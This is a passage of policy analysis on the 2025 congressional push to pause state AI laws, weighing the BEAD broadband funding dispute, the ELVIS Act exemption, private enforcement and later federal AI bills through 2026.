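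Later events partly supported each side. States kept legislating, as the moratorium's supporters had predicted. By August 2025 five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). New York later passed the RAISE Act. But some of the new laws took similar approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the company had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its support for all three suggests that they did not place conflicting demands on it, though this is little evidence of what a ten-person company would pay to comply.

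In mid-2025, the patchwork of conflicting state laws was mostly a forecast. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, described it as a future risk when he warned against waking up "to a future where 50 different states have enacted 50 conflicting approaches." That risk could be a good reason to act early, because state laws would be harder to override after companies had paid to comply with them and voters had come to rely on them. But it was a weaker reason to suspend laws already in force, since no one had shown that more than a few of them conflicted.

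### Was it a giveaway to Big Tech?

Large technology companies wanted the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that it was a top priority for Meta and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, a prominent Trump ally. Most companies left the lobbying to their trade associations. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the Financial Times, reported that INCOMPAS, an internet and telecommunications group led by former congressman Chip Pickering, pressed senators for the ten-year ban on behalf of members that included Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. None of the four would comment to the Financial Times, according to AppleInsider. Apple was not a member of INCOMPAS.

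OpenAI's role is less clear. Altman asked for a single federal framework in May, before the moratorium reached a vote, and by August OpenAI was pushing alongside Meta and Google to block state rules. This is good evidence of what the company wanted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lobbied for this provision in June.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley also called the moratorium "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors out there."

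Anthropic was the main exception among the leading AI developers. On June 5, the day Cruz released his text, Amodei published an essay in The New York Times opposing the moratorium, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes. He called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable," including the fear of inconsistent state laws and of losing ground to China. But he considered a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that he thought could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds."

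Amodei wanted a national standard requiring AI developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks they find. He suggested that state laws should be just as narrow and could give way once the national standard existed. Heinrich had taken a similar position in May. The standard would also have required less change from Anthropic than from some of its competitors, since the company already published its test results voluntarily. Still, Amodei's essay makes it hard to argue that the AI industry as a whole wrote the moratorium for its own benefit.

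Supporters answered the charge that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech by arguing that the state laws themselves favored large companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told senators in September that varying state laws gave "more power" to large companies with the resources to comply (Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*). A start-up can't spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in sales, as Meta can. The manufacturers' and retailers' associations also backed the moratorium, so support extended well beyond Silicon Valley.

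The economic argument is plausible, but it doesn't refute the charge. Lobbyists for Meta and Google worked hard to get rid of state rules, which would be odd if those rules mainly protected the two companies from smaller rivals. More likely, the rules would have burdened everyone, with small firms paying more relative to their size and large ones facing bigger bills and lawsuits, so a moratorium would have helped both. Congress could have helped start-ups by exempting small companies and leaving states free to regulate the largest ones, but no version of the moratorium distinguished between companies by size.

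## The disputes over broadband money, exempted laws and a federal replacement

Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much broadband money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's committee announced on June 25 that a state would have to pause those laws only if it chose to take part of the new $500 million. Cantwell answered that the text put all $42.45 billion of BEAD at risk. Which of them was right depends on the draft and on whether the state took the new money.

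### A state that refuses the new money

In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell used a hypothetical example in which Utah turned down the new money and kept enforcing its law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. The Commerce Department had obligated $317 million of the original BEAD money to the state.

Utah had been promised its $317 million but could not yet spend most of it. To spend the money, states needed further approval from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, according to *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025). Weiner had been the agency's chief counsel.

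Under the June 25 text, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, the pause bound only states and localities that were obligated BEAD money on or after the day the bill became law. Utah's award was older, so on a plain reading the state could have kept both its money and its law. Cruz's office relied on this point, telling Broadband Breakfast that all the original funds were already obligated and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new $500 million.

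Cantwell relied on a different clause, which barred NTIA from obligating any amounts "made available to carry out this section" for the expenditures of a state "or any other subgrantee" that was not complying with the pause. As in the June 5 text, "this section" covered all of BEAD. Utah had not yet signed contracts with its subgrantees, which were mostly the internet companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that those contracts would be new obligations and that the $317 million would therefore be frozen until Utah gave up its AI law.

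Her argument had a gap, because the clause required compliance only "as applicable," and the pause applied only to states and localities that received newly obligated money. When Utah signs a contract with an internet company, it obligates money to the company and receives none itself. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that NTIA could still treat those contracts as obligations that triggered the pause. That reading seems strained when a private company builds the network, but less so when a county does.

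The text also required every state, even one that took no new money, to certify in its BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause. Utah could have truthfully certified compliance because the pause did not bind it. But NTIA might have rejected the certification, and the Center for American Progress warned that the state would then have had little recourse except to sue.

Finally, the text let NTIA deobligate, or take back, the grants of a state that broke the pause. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that this power "clearly and unambiguously" covered the original $42.45 billion. They saw a narrower danger for a state that had refused the new money, such as Utah in Cantwell's example. NTIA could take back the state's original award for another reason, such as poor performance or waste, and if it then awarded the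 money again after the bill became law, the pause would apply. Cantwell left out this step and described NTIA punishing Utah for breaking a pause that probably did not yet apply to it.

A state that accepted the new money would have risked much more. Utah would have received about $3.5 million if NTIA had divided the money, minus the $25 million set aside for purchasing agreements, in the same proportions as the original fund. Accepting it would have put Utah's whole $317 million at risk if the state later broke the pause, even by accident. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, gave the same warning about accepting "even one dollar."

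Cruz better described how the June 25 text treated a state that refused, but he was wrong that only the $500 million was at stake, because the text also put the original money within NTIA's reach, as Cantwell said. She overstated the effect when she described every state's award as frozen until the state complied.

Much would also have depended on NTIA, which Weiner noted could attach new conditions when it approved a state's plan, and whose BEAD decisions she said were unusually hard to challenge in court. She added that the drafters could easily have limited the condition to the new money with a cross-reference. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick weakened Cruz's case by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI," which an optional program could do only if every state joined.

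### What the parliamentarian's rulings settled

The parliamentarian first cleared the provision in a ruling announced on June 21. On the evening of June 25, she met Cruz and Cantwell and raised concerns that it might break the Senate's rules, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Cantwell told reporters the next day that the parliamentarian wanted a rewrite. Hawley called the second review "unusual but wonderful." Cruz's spokesperson would not discuss the talks and told Democrats not to "wishcast in public." A person familiar with the matter said the problem was that it was unclear which pot of money the condition covered, as Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported.

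The Senate parliamentarian's June 27 ruling confined the conditions to the new $500 million, which showed that Cantwell's objection was serious enough to change the bill. The ruling settled what the Byrd Rule required, but it could not settle how NTIA or a court would later read the new wording.

The June 27 rewrite fixed most of what Cantwell had complained about. In an update to its article, the Center for American Progress said the changes addressed nearly every problem it had found with the original BEAD money, though it still worried about one phrase in the clause providing the new funds. Under this version, Utah could probably have refused the $500 million, kept its $317 million and continued enforcing its law, so Cruz's claim was right for a state in that position.

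On June 30, Cruz's office maintained that states could lose BEAD funding only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). That claim was narrower than the one it had made five days earlier, because it left a participating state's original award at risk. That risk probably explains why Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, considered their objection about the money still relevant that afternoon, while the Center for American Progress thought most of the problem was solved.

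The Blackburn-Cruz amendment kept the same arrangement but shortened it from ten years to five. Utah could still have refused the new money. Cantwell now argued that Lutnick could make refusal impossible by distributing that money through BEAD's formula and rejecting any state plan that left it out. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong." The amendment's text supported Cruz's position, since it applied only to states that accepted new money, but Cantwell was predicting how Lutnick would use his power to approve plans.

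Her prediction looks less far-fetched now. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD money from states whose AI laws it found onerous, as far as federal law allowed. This was money left over after states had paid for their networks. The order shows that the administration was willing to use broadband money against state AI laws without a moratorium from Congress, though it does not prove that the amendment would have let Lutnick force states to take new funds.

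### The burden test and the ELVIS Act

Blackburn's main worry was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which has protected a person's voice, including simulations of it, since July 2024. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized imitation or who distributes a tool mainly designed to make one.

Before the compromise, Cruz had insisted that the text did "not impact in any way" the Tennessee law, according to Privacy Daily. The compromise was supposed to remove doubt by listing voice laws among its exemptions. But a listed law still had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving its broader purpose, and a court would have had to decide what the burden should be proportionate to.

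If the comparison is with the burden on people who don't use AI, the ELVIS Act would probably not be exempt. Arnold and Bullock (2025) took roughly this view in a second commentary, also titled *The AI Moratorium*, which the Institute for Law & AI published on the night the deal appeared. They wrote that such laws "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs," so nearly all of the burden would fall on AI companies. They thought the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected.

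The burden phrase came at the end of the list, directly after "a body of common law," meaning law that judges develop through their decisions, so it could be read as limiting only the common law. Arnold and Bullock thought the comma before the phrase suggested that it limited everything on the list. They also argued that it would be odd to write the test for common law alone, because common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI disproportionately.

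The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took the opposite view. It treated the list as a clarification, on the grounds that the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws. It predicted that states would abuse the exemption by passing laws that regulated AI "without calling it such." It said little about the disputed phrase beyond "I do not read it that way."

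A better defense was that courts are reluctant to read a statute so that some of its words have no effect, and Congress was unlikely to name laws protecting a person's voice but exclude the best-known example. A judge could also have weighed the burden against the law's purpose. If Tennessee needs to restrict voice-cloning software to stop voice cloning, the burden is arguably not undue, even if it falls mostly on AI companies.

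The two halves of the ELVIS Act might have fared differently in court. The rule against publishing an imitation could cover a human mimic as well as software, so it looks fairly general. The rule against distributing tools falls mostly on AI companies and would have been easier to challenge. Arnold and Bullock were probably too confident that the law would lose, but they were right to warn that companies would challenge it in court. Blackburn had been promised protection for the law, but under the compromise Tennessee would have had to defend it in a lawsuit, which the state might have won.

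The test also weakened the exemption for generally applicable laws, which the June 25 text had exempted no matter how much they burdened AI. In a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, the AFL-CIO objected that under the compromise even long-standing common law would have to pass the new test. This was a real loss in the bill's wording, but probably a small one in practice if Arnold and Bullock were right about common law.

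Other state laws fit none of the categories named in the list. One is a Maryland law that regulates AI directly. It requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment to do so fairly and transparently, according to the Center for American Progress' *4 Reasons the Senate's AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025).

Cantwell overstated her argument about robocalls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* warned that the amendment would override state limits on automatic dialing, including a 1981 Arkansas law. The bill's definition of an automated decision system might cover a modern system that analyzes data to choose whom to call, but it would not obviously cover an old machine that dials numbers and plays a recording.

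### Private lawsuits and "Section 230 on steroids"

Bullock and Arnold thought companies, not just Commerce, could "probably" enforce the moratorium. The bill provided that no state bound by the pause "may enforce" certain laws, and it did not make the loss of grant money the only penalty. They compared the bill to the Airline Deregulation Act, which the Supreme Court allowed airlines to use in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) to stop Texas from enforcing rules on how they advertised fares.

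A company that expected a state to sue it under an AI law could have asked a federal court to declare that the moratorium blocked the suit. If the state had already sued, the company could have raised the moratorium as a defense. A state would therefore have faced challenges even if Commerce had been willing to overlook a breach.

This is hard to reconcile with Cruz's description of the moratorium as a condition on a grant. Arnold and Bullock argued that letting outside companies sue might also have broken the Byrd Rule, because it is not a necessary condition of spending federal money. A sentence making denial or withdrawal of the new BEAD money the only remedy would have solved the problem. As of June 30, they still considered it unresolved, and the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on it.

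Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids." Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites and apps from most lawsuits over what their users post. Someone defamed on Facebook can sue the person who wrote the post, but generally not Facebook.

The comparison with Section 230 works best for the range of conduct covered. Section 230 does not usually protect a company from claims about its own content, but the moratorium could have blocked state laws on the output of a company's own chatbot or the way its hiring software ranks people. Cantwell was especially worried about claims that social media companies had designed algorithms to addict children. Courts already disagreed about how far Section 230 covers such claims, and the burden test would have given the companies another defense.

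The moratorium would have given companies weaker legal protection than Section 230 does. Section 230 is permanent and applies in every state, while the compromise would have lasted five years and bound only states that accepted the broadband money. A company can often use Section 230 to get a case dismissed early, but the compromise's burden test could have required a long argument about a law's costs and purposes before the company got any protection.

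Cantwell also exaggerated when she warned of a direct impact on thousands of pending lawsuits. The moratorium would have restricted enforcement by states and their political subdivisions, which plainly included cases brought by attorneys general and probably those brought by school districts. It is much less clear that a parent suing TikTok would count as a state enforcing its law, although the company could have argued that the court was enforcing it. The amendment would have given companies a new defense in some important cases, but a state could have avoided this by declining a grant, so "on steroids" is hard to justify.

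### Would Congress have written its own rules?

Cantwell correctly predicted that Congress would not legislate soon. By early December 2026, it had passed no general AI law. The supporters were also right that states would pass more laws. California enacted a law on the most capable models, known as frontier AI, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

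Republicans tried again in November 2025 through the annual defense bill. Markey and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts urged Senate Democrats to oppose any defense bill that contained a moratorium (Markey and Warren, 2025). They said Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome, because this time they could filibuster. The final bill left the moratorium out.

Trump signed his executive order soon afterward. Besides the broadband condition, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to be proposed to Congress. A president cannot override state laws by order alone, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

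In June 2026, Obernolte, who had defended the House moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that paired preemption with federal rules. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Utah's disclosure rule would presumably have survived. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

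This was much closer to what Heinrich and other Democrats had asked for in 2025, but it did not satisfy everyone who had fought the moratorium. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Some opponents, then, wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress, even with a federal law in place.

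The main federal proposals in December 2026 would have left stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three, none of which had passed, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

This record supports the Democrats' doubts about Congress, but it doesn't show what Congress would have done under a moratorium. Supporters could argue that suspending state laws would have forced Congress to act. It seems at least as likely that companies would have had less reason to accept federal rules once the state rules were gone. The June 2026 draft is some evidence for this second possibility, because Roll Call reported that it would have "federalized" safety laws that California, New York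 and Illinois had already passed. Still, only seventeen months had passed since the Senate vote, and even the Blackburn-Cruz compromise would have given Congress five years.
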